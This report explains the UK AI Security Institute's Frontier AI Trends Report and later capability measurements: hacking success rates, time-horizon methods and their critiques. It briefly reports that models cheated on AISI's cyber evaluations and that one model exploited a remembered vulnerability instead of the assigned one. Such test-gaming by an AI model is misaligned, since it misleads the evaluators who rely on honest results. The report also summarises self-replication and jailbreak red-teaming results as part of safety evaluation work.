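# The UK AI Security Institute's Frontier AI Trends Report and its findings on capability growth

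## The report, the institute behind it and how to read its charts

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published its *Frontier AI Trends Report* on 18 December 2025. The report describes how quickly the abilities of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, have grown. It pools the results of two years of government testing on more than 30 of these models, none of which it names. The tests cover hacking, chemistry and biology, software work, the skills a model would need to copy itself onto other computers, and the defences that developers build against misuse.

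### The institute and its access to models

The British government launched AISI, then called the AI Safety Institute, on 2 November 2023, at the time of its AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. The launch made an existing team, the Frontier AI Taskforce, permanent, according to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*. The government's founding paper, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), gave it the mission to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. It was to test advanced systems, do basic research on safety, and help governments, companies, academics and the public exchange information. Ministers did not make it a regulator, and it does not declare any system safe or take responsibility for release decisions.

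The institute took its present name on 14 February 2025. In the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, focused the institute on risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The new focus excluded bias and freedom of speech. Kyle said the institute's work would not change, although the 2023 paper had listed biased outputs among the things to evaluate. The trends report follows the later remit, and most of its pages cover weapons-related science, hacking and loss of control. The AI Security Institute describes itself as a research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, with over 100 technical staff.

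AISI depends on developers for access to models. Narayan (2025), the minister responsible, told Parliament in *Artificial Intelligence* that the institute tests models before and after release, in voluntary collaboration with the companies. *Our 2025 year in review*, by AISI's director (Beaumont, 2025), lists a research partnership with Google DeepMind, and government agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere that include commitments to work with AISI.

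According to the appendix to the web edition of the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, testers reach a model through an API, an interface that lets outside software send the model text and receive its replies. The model stays on the developer's computers. Testers work with checkpoints, which are saved versions of a model. Some are tested before the public can use them, and some have different safeguards from the public version. Testers often cannot fine-tune a model, which means training it further for a particular purpose.

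No law obliges a company to grant any of this. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) describes the arrangement as fragile, citing the autumn of 2026, when the White House asked developers to keep new models from AISI until American agencies had finished their own reviews. The interruption lasted 17 days. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) reported that the Trump administration had withdrawn the request, and on 12 October the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) confirmed that AISI was evaluating the latest generation of models. A month later, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, listed the lack of statutory powers over model access among ten gaps in the country's AI safety framework.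 The tests in the 2025 report all came before this dispute, but any later edition will also depend on companies granting access voluntarily.

### What the report covers

Until December 2025, AISI had shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies. In *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, AISI explained that it was publishing more widely because AI development was moving at a pace that could change many parts of people's lives, and the public needed data to navigate it. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* was more combative, promising "hard numbers" in a debate often driven by speculation. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) added that officials would use the findings to inform policy and guide their work with developers. AISI intends to publish regular editions.

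The report covers large language models released between 2022 and October 2025. AISI began testing only in November 2023, so it must have tested the earliest ones well after their release. Most are closed models, which users can reach only through the developer. Some are open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run; AISI often calls these "open-source". The charts group results by subject and omit model and company names, which avoids ranking developers but prevents outsiders from checking a result against other tests of the same model. The government was similarly reticent in January 2026, when an MP asked which companies had given AISI early access to their latest models and Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, declined to give a running commentary.

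AISI lists six methods of testing:

- Auto-graded task sets consist of questions or short hacking exercises that software can mark.
- Long-form tasks call for an extended piece of work, such as a protocol, the step-by-step instructions for a laboratory procedure.
- Agent tasks put a model in a simulated environment, for instance a computer network, and leave it to find its own way through many steps.
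- In expert red-teaming, specialists attack a system, for example by devising jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to answer requests its developer has trained it to refuse.
- Human uplift studies compare how well people do a task with a model's help and without it.
- Human-impact studies measure the effects of a model on the people who use it, such as emotional dependence.

AISI does not use every method in every subject, and it left some results out of the report. It also withheld the details of its most sensitive tasks to avoid helping anyone misuse them.

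The main findings on capabilities and safeguards are these:

| Finding | Start value | End value | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on apprentice-level hacking tasks (for people with 1–3 years' experience) | Under 9% | 50% | Late 2023 to late 2025 |
| Expert-level hacking tasks (10 years' experience or more) | No model completed any | First model completed some | Before 2025; 2025 |
| Length of hacking task, in expert working time, that models complete half the time | Under 10 minutes | Over 1 hour; doubling about every 8 months | Early 2023 to mid-2025 |
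| Success on software tasks that take a person over an hour | Under 5% | Over 40% | Late 2023 to mid-2025 |
| Biology questions, score relative to PhD-level experts | −0.4 | +0.6 | 2022 to 2025 |
| Laboratory troubleshooting, score relative to experts | Below experts | Almost 90% above experts | Before mid-2024; 2025 |
| Success on simplified self-replication tasks | Under 5% | Over 60% | Early 2023 to summer 2025 |
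| Expert time to find a jailbreak that works across many biological misuse requests | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours | Two models released six months apart, 2024–2025 |
| Lag of open-weight models behind closed ones (outside data) | Longer; no single figure | 4 to 8 months | 2023 to 2025 |

Several of these figures have since changed. By September 2026, *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026) was citing AISI tests from that May in which the length of hacking tasks models could complete had doubled every five months since late 2024.

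AISI states that the report is not a forecast and is meant to show broad trends, not to compare particular models or developers. In its summary of the findings, AISI softens the first disclaimer by urging readers to take seriously the possibility that the trends will continue, though it grants that they may not. Anyone planning for the next few years will be tempted to extend the trend lines anyway.

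The report also covers AI's effects on society. AISI measured people's views on political issues before and after conversations with different models, and found that larger models, trained with more computing power, changed views more. According to Beaumont, this research had over 76,000 participants. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. In a survey of 2,028 people chosen to match the UK census, 33% had used AI for emotional purposes in the past year, 8% did so weekly and 4% daily.

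### How to read a chart

The chart of biology and chemistry questions shows most of the conventions. Time runs along the horizontal axis, and each model is placed at the date of its first release, regardless of when AISI tested it. This is true even for some models from before 2025 that AISI tested using a later checkpoint. If the later checkpoint was better than the original, the chart makes the older model look stronger than it was on that date, and progress since then looks slower. AISI therefore warns that it may understate the pace of improvement in places.

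The best-so-far line through the chart marks the highest score that any tested model had reached by each date. When a new model beats every earlier one, the line jumps at that model's release date. It then stays flat until another model does better, even if weaker models are released in between. Because the line follows only the strongest model in the sample, it doesn't show how the typical product on the market performs.

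The vertical axis shows the model's score relative to the expert baseline, which is the score human specialists got on the same questions. AISI set the baseline with people who had PhDs in the relevant subjects or equivalent professional experience. They scored 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. A relative score is the model's score divided by the experts' score, minus one. A model at +0.6 in biology therefore scored 1.6 times the experts' 38%, or about 61%. Reading +0.6 as 60 percentage points above the baseline would wrongly give 98%. The 2022 models, at −0.4, scored about 23% in biology.

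The chart in the PDF edition puts the baseline at 1.0, while AISI's text puts it at zero, so 1.6 on the chart is the same result as +0.6 in the text. The biology line crosses the baseline in the first quarter of 2024 and the chemistry line in the third. A perfect score would be about +1.6 in biology but only about +1.1 in chemistry, because the chemistry experts scored higher than the biology experts.

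Charts of hacking and software tasks show the success rate on the vertical axis, from 0 to 100%, with no expert baseline. They reflect human ability by sorting tasks according to the years of experience they require or the time they would take an expert. Some charts also have a separate marker for reasoning models, which AISI describes as working through a problem step by step before they answer.

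Each point is a model's average success rate over all the tasks in a set. Unless a caption states otherwise, AISI gave every task to every model ten times, so a model that succeeded in three attempts has a success rate of 0.3 on that task. The vertical bars around some points show the standard error, which is the standard deviation of the task rates divided by the square root of the number of tasks. For example, if a set has 100 tasks and their success rates have a standard deviation of 0.4, the standard error is 0.4 divided by 10, or 4 percentage points. Because the standard error depends on the number of tasks, a set with few tasks has wide bars however often the testers repeat each one. AISI advises against reading much into small differences between points.

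A score also depends on how testers set up the model, especially on tasks that take many steps. A language model by itself only produces text. To work on a computer, it needs a scaffold, which is software that gives it tools, such as a command line or web search, and lets it act, see the result and act again. Testers also set a token budget, a cap on how much text the model may read and write during one attempt. (Tokens are the short pieces of text, often parts of words, that a model processes.) Elicitation is the effort testers put into getting a model's best performance by improving the scaffold, rewording the instructions or raising the budget.

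To measure how much this effort can change a result, AISI staff spent two weeks improving one leading model's scaffold for hacking tasks. They changed the tool through which the model runs commands, added information on known attack patterns to its standing instructions, and reorganised the scaffold for longer tasks. The same model's success rate rose by nearly 10 percentage points with a budget of 2.5 million tokens per attempt. To reach a 25% success rate, the improved scaffold needed only about 13% of the tokens that an unoptimised one used. The size of the gain is uncertain because AISI's main text reports it on the "development set", the tasks set aside for trying out changes, while the chart's caption describes that set as separate from the one in the comparison. If the main text is right, part of the improvement may come from fitting the scaffold to those particular tasks.

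The same effect appears in software engineering. On SWE-bench, a public collection of programming problems, AISI compared the strongest models in a minimal scaffold with the best agents that outside developers had built around such models. Historically, a new model in the minimal scaffold did worse than even the previous generation's best agent, though the gap was closing in the latest tests. Low scores in the report are therefore best read as what a model managed under AISI's conditions. AISI expects that it may be underestimating models' maximum capabilities, because it does not always build a special scaffold and gives models less computing power per attempt than they could use.

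## Success rates on short hacking tasks, from apprentice to expert

The trends report's main hacking figures come from narrow cyber tasks, which are self-contained exercises that each test one skill, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a program. AISI has kept using these tasks since publishing the report, so the results now extend into 2026.

### How a task works

The tasks are capture-the-flag exercises, a format from hacking competitions. Each exercise is a small system, such as a website or a compiled program, with a deliberate weakness and a short string of text, the flag, hidden where only a successful attack can reach it. A scaffold lets the model run commands on the system. The model looks for the weakness, writes an exploit (code or input that takes advantage of it), reads the result and tries again until it recovers the flag or uses up its token budget.

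Software marks each attempt by checking the flag, so scoring takes little effort and no human judgement. However, a model that finds the flaw but fails to exploit it scores the same as one that makes no progress. Checking the flag also does not show how the model obtained it, which matters because AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the same month, lists the main skills the suite tests, including vulnerability research and exploitation, attacks on websites, cryptography, and reverse engineering, which means working out what a program does without its source code. AISI has published Inspect Cyber, the framework it uses to build and run the tasks, but keeps the tasks private. Keeping them private lowers the risk that the answers are in a model's training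 data.

### The four difficulty levels

AISI grades each task by the skill and experience a person would need to complete it. By July 2026 the full suite had 96 tasks. For comparisons over time AISI uses a subset of 70, which AISI divides as follows:

| Level | Experience needed | AISI's examples of such people | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | Some technical background, little or no security knowledge | Data analysts, engineers | 18 |
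| Apprentice | 1–3 years in security | Less-skilled hackers for hire, opportunistic criminals | 25 |
| Practitioner | 3–10 years, or a specialism in one area | Ransomware developers, analysts who monitor networks for attacks | 19 |
| Expert | 10 years or more | Veterans with deep knowledge of several areas of attack and defence | 8 |

The Frontier AI Trends Report defines apprentice level, the second on its scale, inconsistently. The list of milestones at the front gives less than one year of experience, while the glossary at the back gives one to three years. The glossary is the better guide because it leaves no gaps between levels, and the AI Security Institute repeated the one-to-three-year range in July 2026. Readers who rely on the definition at the front will place the 2023 models too low on the human scale and so overestimate how much models have improved since.

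A model that solved every non-expert and apprentice task in the subset, and nothing harder, would average 61% over all 70 tasks. The eight expert tasks are only 11% of the total, so even a large gain on them barely changes the overall average. The expert score is also imprecise. If the success rates of individual tasks had a standard deviation of 0.4, the standard error would be 8 percentage points for the 25 apprentice tasks and 14 for the eight expert ones.

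The levels also describe difficulty for people, which is an imperfect guide to difficulty for a model. AISI has found that models struggle with some tasks that people finish quickly, but easily complete others that people find hard. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the test suite, even as average scores rise.

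### The results up to late 2025

The best model's success rate on apprentice tasks rose from under 9% in late 2023 to just over 10% in early 2024, a change too small to mean much with so few tasks. Almost all the growth to 50% came afterwards. A model could reach 50% by always solving half the tasks and never solving the other half, or by solving each task on half its attempts. These two cases would pose different problems for a defender.

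The expert-level milestone of 2025, when a model first completed any such task, required only one success, so it is weak evidence of reliability. If a model made ten attempts at each of eight expert tasks and recovered one flag in the 80 attempts, it would reach the milestone with a success rate of 1.25%. If it solved that one task on every attempt and no others, its rate would be 12.5%. A reliable model would solve most of the eight on most attempts, and AISI did not say that any model could do this in 2025. As late as March 2026, AISI wrote in *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* that leading models completed apprentice tasks "frequently" and expert tasks "occasionally".

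A model that succeeds only occasionally can still be useful to an attacker, who can try again. In the March tests, with a budget of 50 million tokens, an attempt cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. A model that succeeds one time in ten would therefore cost about $100 per success. This calculation assumes that failed attempts have no other consequences, which is true in the test but often false on a real network, where a failed attack can alert its defenders.

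### Scores in 2026 and the ceiling of the suite

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and released it to a limited group of organisations. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the model succeeded on expert-level tasks 73% of the time, whereas no model could complete such a task before April 2025. UC Today's *Is Claude Mythos All It’s Hyped Up to Be?* put its success rate on apprentice-level tasks above 85%.

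The two figures need to be interpreted differently because AISI used different token budgets. On apprentice tasks, it capped every model since 2022 at 2.5 million tokens per attempt, so the rise to over 85% reflects better models. On practitioner and expert tasks, it gave Mythos Preview up to 50 million tokens and compared it only with models released since August 2025 and given the same budget.

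In the March tests, about 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only after the testers raised the token budget from 10 million to 50 million. AISI found that each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate, and that newer models gained more from the extra tokens than older ones. Some of the increase from the first expert-level success in 2025 to the 73% success rate in 2026 therefore comes from letting models work for longer. The public figures are not detailed enough to separate this effect exactly from improvements in the models, so it would be a mistake to draw one trend line through both results.

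A month later the suite was close to its ceiling, where models solve nearly every task and the test can no longer measure improvement. By then AISI had tested a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives their results on the six tasks that would take a human expert eight hours or more. With the cap at 2.5 million tokens, the newer checkpoint solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five of the six every time, and solved the sixth every time once the testers removed the cap.

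These six tasks are the longest in the suite, but AISI sorts tasks by length separately from difficulty, so the result cannot be converted into an expert-level success rate. The earlier version of Mythos Preview still failed more than a quarter of the time at expert level. Even so, AISI concluded that some of the latest models were at the limit of what the suite could measure. Without the token cap, success rates are so high that AISI cannot calculate time horizons from them. AISI keeps the cap partly for this reason, so the suite now distinguishes between the best models only because AISI limits how many tokens they can use.

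AISI has since relied more on other tests for the newest models. As of late October 2026, its blog lists no later post devoted to a closed model's scores on the narrow suite. Anthropic reported that AISI tested Claude Opus 5, a later model, on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model must carry out an attack of many linked steps. The narrow tasks are still useful for models some way behind the frontier. In July 2026, AISI used the 70-task subset to compare open-weight models with closed ones.

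### What the tasks leave out

A capture-the-flag exercise removes much of the work of a real attack. The model does not have to choose a victim, find a way into an organisation or decide which of thousands of machines is worth attacking. The exercise's designers have also made sure that the target contains a flaw, whereas a real attacker may spend weeks on a program that has no usable flaw.

The model can also try hundreds of inputs without setting off an alarm, because nobody is monitoring the exercise. Even AISI's cyber ranges, which are closer to real networks, have had no active defenders, no defensive software and no penalty for actions that would trigger a security alert. AISI points out that a real intrusion also requires an attacker to link dozens of steps across several machines, while even an expert-level exercise tests specific skills in isolation. A high score is therefore good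 evidence that a model has those skills, but much weaker evidence that it could use them against a well-defended company.

### Growth on other benchmarks

An index compiled outside AISI shows the same steep rise. The research organisation Epoch AI built it in June 2026 from about fifteen cyber benchmarks, mostly tests of building exploits. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of three to thirteen months, and that GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead. This supports AISI's finding of a jump in the spring of 2026, but it is not an independent check, because the index includes AISI's cyber ranges and counts each of AISI's four difficulty levels as a separate benchmark.

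Models were also nearing the maximum score on several public benchmarks. Epoch AI judged that Mythos Preview had essentially saturated Cybench, a set of 40 professional-level exercises from four hacking competitions, and CyberGym, in which models try to crash programs using 1,507 known vulnerabilities. Scores also rose quickly on newer tests such as ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University. It uses 41 flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and gives credit for each stage on the way to arbitrary code execution, where an attacker can run any code on the target. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British and American test published in July, found that the most capable models reached that last stage on 20 of the 41 flaws on average. In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported a score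 of 100% for the company's new model.

That score is probably too high. OpenAI counted the best results from five attempts at each flaw and warned that the model may have seen old vulnerabilities in training. In one task, GPT-6 Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, so it broke in using a different one it recalled from 2024. OpenAI then built a new version of the test from flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, after the model's knowledge cutoff. GPT-6 Astra still achieved arbitrary code execution far more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, so memory cannot account for the whole improvement.

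The security company Irregular, which worked with OpenAI to test GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, has a suite of short exercises that resembles AISI's. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Astra averaged 100% on vulnerability research and exploitation, up from 85% for Sol, and 100% on simulated network attacks, up from 94%. On evasion it scored 52%, up from 51%. The whole suite has only 22 exercises, so the evasion figure is based on few tasks, but it suggests that models can get better at breaking into systems without getting equally better at avoiding defences.

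Irregular's FrontierCyber benchmark removes another simplification of capture-the-flag exercises by giving the model an objective and real, current software or hardware, with no planted flaw or prepared route. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges but only 30% of the medium and 39% of the hard ones. Neither model solved any of the seven challenges in the top tier, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

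OpenAI's own specialists did see such attacks after giving GPT-6 Astra web access and up to 64 subordinate agents. The model took 29 hours to find new flaws in a widely used browser and build a working attack on a version that lacked some of its usual protections. It needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. OpenAI reported that, in a separate test, the model found and exploited a new flaw in a hardened operating-system kernel within 12 hours. The specialists chose the targets and supplied the source code, but gave the model no hints about where to look.

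## Task length measured in human working time

AISI also uses its short hacking tasks to calculate time horizons. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that a model completes with a stated probability, usually 50% or 80%. Readers who have not seen the tasks can interpret a time horizon more easily than a success rate, because they can compare minutes and hours with work they know. The method comes from METR, a research non-profit.

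### How to calculate a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as picking out the shell script from four file names, take a person a few seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and making a program that tests trading strategies run 30 times faster takes eight hours.

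METR first measured how long the tasks take people. Professionals with an average of about five years' experience made more than 800 attempts, totalling 2,529 hours. For each task, METR took the geometric mean of the successful times. With two times, this is the square root of their product, so 30 minutes and two hours give one hour. For 21 tasks, researchers estimated the time instead.

METR then ran each model about eight times on each task. Models succeed less often on longer tasks. For each model, Kwa and colleagues fitted a logistic curve, which falls in an S shape from near-certain success on very short tasks to near-certain failure on very long ones. Their formula is equivalent to:

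p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵝ)

Here p is the chance of success and t is the time the task takes a person. Each model has its own h and β, chosen to best match its results. When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The larger β is, the more steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer.

Setting p to 0.8 in the same curve gives the 80% horizon, which is h divided by 4 to the power 1/β. If β is 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon, so a model that completes one-hour tasks 50% of the time completes 15-minute tasks 80% of the time. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, which corresponds to a β of about 0.8 to 1.

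*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) applies the idea of a half-life to METR's results. If a model runs the same risk of a fatal mistake in every minute of a task, its chance of success halves with each fixed increase in the task's length, and its 80% horizon is about a third of its 50% horizon. The measured gap between the two horizons is wider, probably because tasks of the same length vary widely in how hard they are for models.

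To find the rate of growth, Kwa and colleagues plotted the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fitted a straight line, which is equivalent to fitting an exponential curve to the horizons. The slope gives a doubling time of 207 days, or about seven months, for 50% horizons, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. For 80% horizons, the doubling time was 204 days. The 50% horizon rose from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for o3 in 2025, which is nearly 12 doublings in about six years.

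A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take human experts, not how long the model works alone. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page of results and common questions, explains that models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A model's chance of success also differs between tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, it solved about a third on every attempt and another third on none. Its results varied between attempts only on the rest, so repeating a failed attempt often won't help.

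### The December 2025 findings

For the trends report, AISI applied METR's method to its own hacking tasks, using experts' estimates of how long each would take a person. The 50% horizon of the best models rose from under ten minutes in early 2023 to over an hour by mid-2025. AISI gave a doubling time of roughly eight months "as an estimated upper bound", so the horizon may be doubling faster than that.

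The eight-month doubling time is consistent with the rise from "under ten minutes" to "over an hour" because those endpoints are loose bounds. Thirty months at that rate is 3.75 doublings, which multiplies the horizon by about 13. A rise from five minutes to 67 minutes, for example, fits both the bounds and the rate. Treating the endpoints as exactly ten minutes and one hour gives only a sixfold increase over the 30 months, and therefore a doubling time of nearly a year, which understates the growth rate.

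For software engineering, AISI reported success rates on long tasks instead of a time horizon. In late 2023, the best models completed under 5% of well-defined tasks that experts estimated would take a person at least an hour. By mid-2025, they completed over 40%.

In the logistic formula with β at 1, a 5% success rate on one-hour tasks corresponds to a 50% horizon of about three minutes, and a 40% success rate to one of 40 minutes. The horizon therefore doubled nearly four times in about 19 months, or about once every five months. This estimate is rough because it uses a β taken from METR's tasks and treats every task as exactly an hour long, but it suggests that models' software skills were growing faster than the eight-month doubling time for hacking would imply.

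### The revision to 4.7 months

In February 2026, AISI estimated that the 80% horizon on its hacking tasks had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. In November 2025, it had estimated a doubling time of eight months at both 50% and 80%, so the change of threshold does not explain the difference. The estimates may differ partly because they cover different periods. The chart in the trends report begins in early 2023, while the newer estimate begins in late 2024, when reasoning models appeared, and so leaves out any slower growth before then.

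At the older rate, doubling every eight months, the horizon would grow about 2.8-fold in one year and eightfold in two. At the newer rate, doubling every 4.7 months, it would grow about 5.9-fold in one year and about 34-fold in two. If the newer rate held, an organisation that planned its defences around the older one would, after two years, face models with horizons more than four times as long as it expected.

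For example, AISI expects Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025, to succeed 80% of the time at hacking tasks that take an expert 16 minutes, if it has 2.5 million tokens per attempt and the tasks resemble those in AISI's suite. If METR's ratio of four to six between the 50% and 80% horizons also holds for hacking, the model's 50% horizon would be between 64 and 96 minutes, which fits the trends report's "over an hour".

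Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed well above both trend lines. AISI could not tell whether they were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend. The longest task in the suite takes an expert 12 hours, and both models were near the limit of what the suite can measure, so their time horizons have very high upper error limits. The five-month doubling time the government was citing in September 2026 is close to the February estimate and does not settle whether a faster trend has begun.

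### Estimates from other researchers

Several groups have used METR's method and reached similar rates. AISI calculated from METR's data that the 80% horizon on software tasks had doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024, or every four months with Mythos Preview included. For hacking, The Decoder reported in *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* that Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm that worked with ten professional security experts, found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024. Peters (2025), in *AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity*, had earlier found a doubling time of about five months across five hacking benchmarks.

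METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) expanded the suite to 228 tasks and re-tested 14 models. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, mainly because the change in tasks lowered the horizons of older models and raised those of newer ones.

| Estimate | Tasks | Period | Success level | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute, December 2025 | Hacking | Early 2023 to mid-2025 | 50% | About 8 months, as an upper bound | At least 2.8-fold |
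| AISI, February 2026 | Hacking | From late 2024 | 80% | 4.7 months | 5.9-fold |
| Lyptus Research, in The Decoder | Hacking | From 2019 | 50% | 9.8 months | 2.3-fold |
| Lyptus Research, in The Decoder | Hacking | From 2024 | 50% | 5.7 months | 4.3-fold |
| Peters | Hacking | About five years to mid-2025 | 50% | About 5 months | 5.3-fold |
| Kwa and colleagues | Software | 2019 to early 2025 | 50% | 6.8 months | 3.4-fold |
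| METR, January 2026 | Software | From 2023 | 50% | 4.3 months | 6.9-fold |
| METR, January 2026 | Software | From 2024 | 50% | 2.9 months | 17-fold |
| METR's data, calculated by AISI | Software | From late 2024 | 80% | 4.2 months | 7.2-fold |

Groups that estimated growth over more than one period found faster growth in the later period, but the later estimate is less certain because it is based on fewer models. The agreement between groups is good evidence that the doubling time is well under a year. However, they all use the same method and test many of the same models, so a flaw in the method could affect every row.

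The groups agree much less about the horizons. In July 2025, Peters found that the best models completed half of the hacking tasks that take people six minutes. AISI's estimate for the same period was over an hour, more than ten times as long. A one-hour horizon therefore means little unless the reader knows the tasks, the token budget and the source of the human times.

### The limits of AISI's estimate

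A study by Lyptus suggests that AISI's cap of 2.5 million tokens per attempt can substantially lower a model's measured time horizon. According to *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, a summary of the study, GPT-5.3 Codex had a 50% horizon of 3.1 hours with two million tokens per attempt. When Lyptus let it retry its failed tasks with ten million tokens, the horizon rose to 10.5 hours. At the rate of progress Lyptus estimated, an increase of that size would take about ten months. Some of the gain probably came from the second attempt itself rather than the extra tokens.

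The human times are another source of error. AISI has timed experts on just over a third of its hacking tasks, and the times for the rest are estimates. It has few timings for the six longest tasks.

If every estimate of task length were twice as long as it should be, every horizon would also be twice as long, but the doubling time would not change. An error changes the doubling time only if it differs between short and long tasks. This probably happened when Kwa and colleagues applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems whose lengths came from annotators' estimates. The estimates were too short for the easiest problems, which lowered the horizons of weaker models and made growth look faster. They measured a doubling time of about 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on METR's own tasks.

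AISI's estimate could contain a similar error in either direction. For example, its experts might have judged the short tasks correctly but estimated twice the true time for the longer ones. A doubling time of 4.7 months gives about 3.4 doublings in the roughly 16 months before February 2026. The error would account for one of those doublings, and the true doubling time would be about 6.7 months.

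AISI also fits the trend to a small number of models. To test how much the result depends on any one of them, it recalculated the doubling time with each model left out in turn. The results ranged from 4.1 to 5.0 months, equivalent to 7.6-fold and 5.3-fold growth a year, respectively. The full uncertainty is wider than that range because the check does not account for errors in the human times or a different choice of tasks.

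### Criticisms of the method and METR's replies

Most published criticism concerns METR's software tasks, but much of it also applies to AISI, which adopted METR's method. One objection is that METR times people who are new to the work. Kwa and colleagues gave five problems from METR's own code to outside contractors and to the staff who maintained it, and the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. One repair took a maintainer five minutes and a contractor 81. METR advises thinking of a two-hour task as one that a new hire or freelancer could finish in two hours, so a model with a two-hour horizon may save an experienced employee far less than two hours.

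METR also discards failed human attempts, which makes hard tasks look shorter than they are. Kwa and colleagues acknowledged this bias but argued that many people had failed for reasons irrelevant to models, such as giving up early to move on to better-paying tasks. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a post on the forum LessWrong, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that accounting for the failures raised models' horizons by 28–47%. A consistent error in task lengths as large as the typical difference in speed between two people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. ErnestScribbler could not test for one remaining bias, which would arise if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people.

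METR's curve also relies on the assumption that tasks become harder for models by the same amount each time the human time doubles. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped this assumption and reanalysed METR's results for 26 models. They found that tasks taking people between two and 30 minutes were about equally hard for models. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

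When Nguyen and Fithian estimated each model's ability directly and rescaled the results, they got an exponential curve almost identical to METR's. But the flat stretch they found weakens the claim that equal multiples of human time represent equal amounts of progress. AISI's chart begins below ten minutes, so if its hacking tasks have a similar flat stretch, some of the early growth reflects a smaller improvement than the increase in minutes suggests. Outsiders would need AISI's results for each task to check this.

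In *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), METR acknowledged that its results were becoming more sensitive to analysis choices as models solved more of the task suite. Correcting one mistake cut the 50% time horizons of recent models by up to 20%. METR still defends the exponential trend because linear and hyperbolic curves fitted the data up to March 2025 much worse.

METR concedes that it has too few long tasks. In January 2026 its suite had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of them. When Claude Opus 4.6 was tested the next month, the confidence interval for its time horizon was five to 66 hours, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. David Rein of METR wrote that the measurement was "extremely noisy". The post *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* criticised the wide intervals and the small number of long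 tasks. In a reply, METR's staff agreed that the model's true horizon was beyond what the suite could measure accurately. They added that most of the uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks, which affects all models together, so differences between models are generally still significant.

Timing humans also becomes expensive as tasks get longer. *BRIDGE* (2026) proposes avoiding new human studies for each benchmark by estimating each task's difficulty from models' results and converting that difficulty into human time. This works only where tasks that take humans longer are also harder for models. Nguyen and Fithian cite earlier work that found only a weak relationship between human time and difficulty for models in video understanding and in a broad range of economically useful tasks.

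The most important practical objection is that METR's tasks are tidier than most jobs. Software can score them, their surroundings rarely change, and a single mistake seldom causes failure. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness" and found that models did worse on messier tasks of the same length, but improved at a similar pace on both messier and tidier tasks. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) used less robust data to estimate time horizons in other fields, including self-driving and computer use. METR found similar exponential trends but very different horizons, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude.

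### Estimates since May 2026

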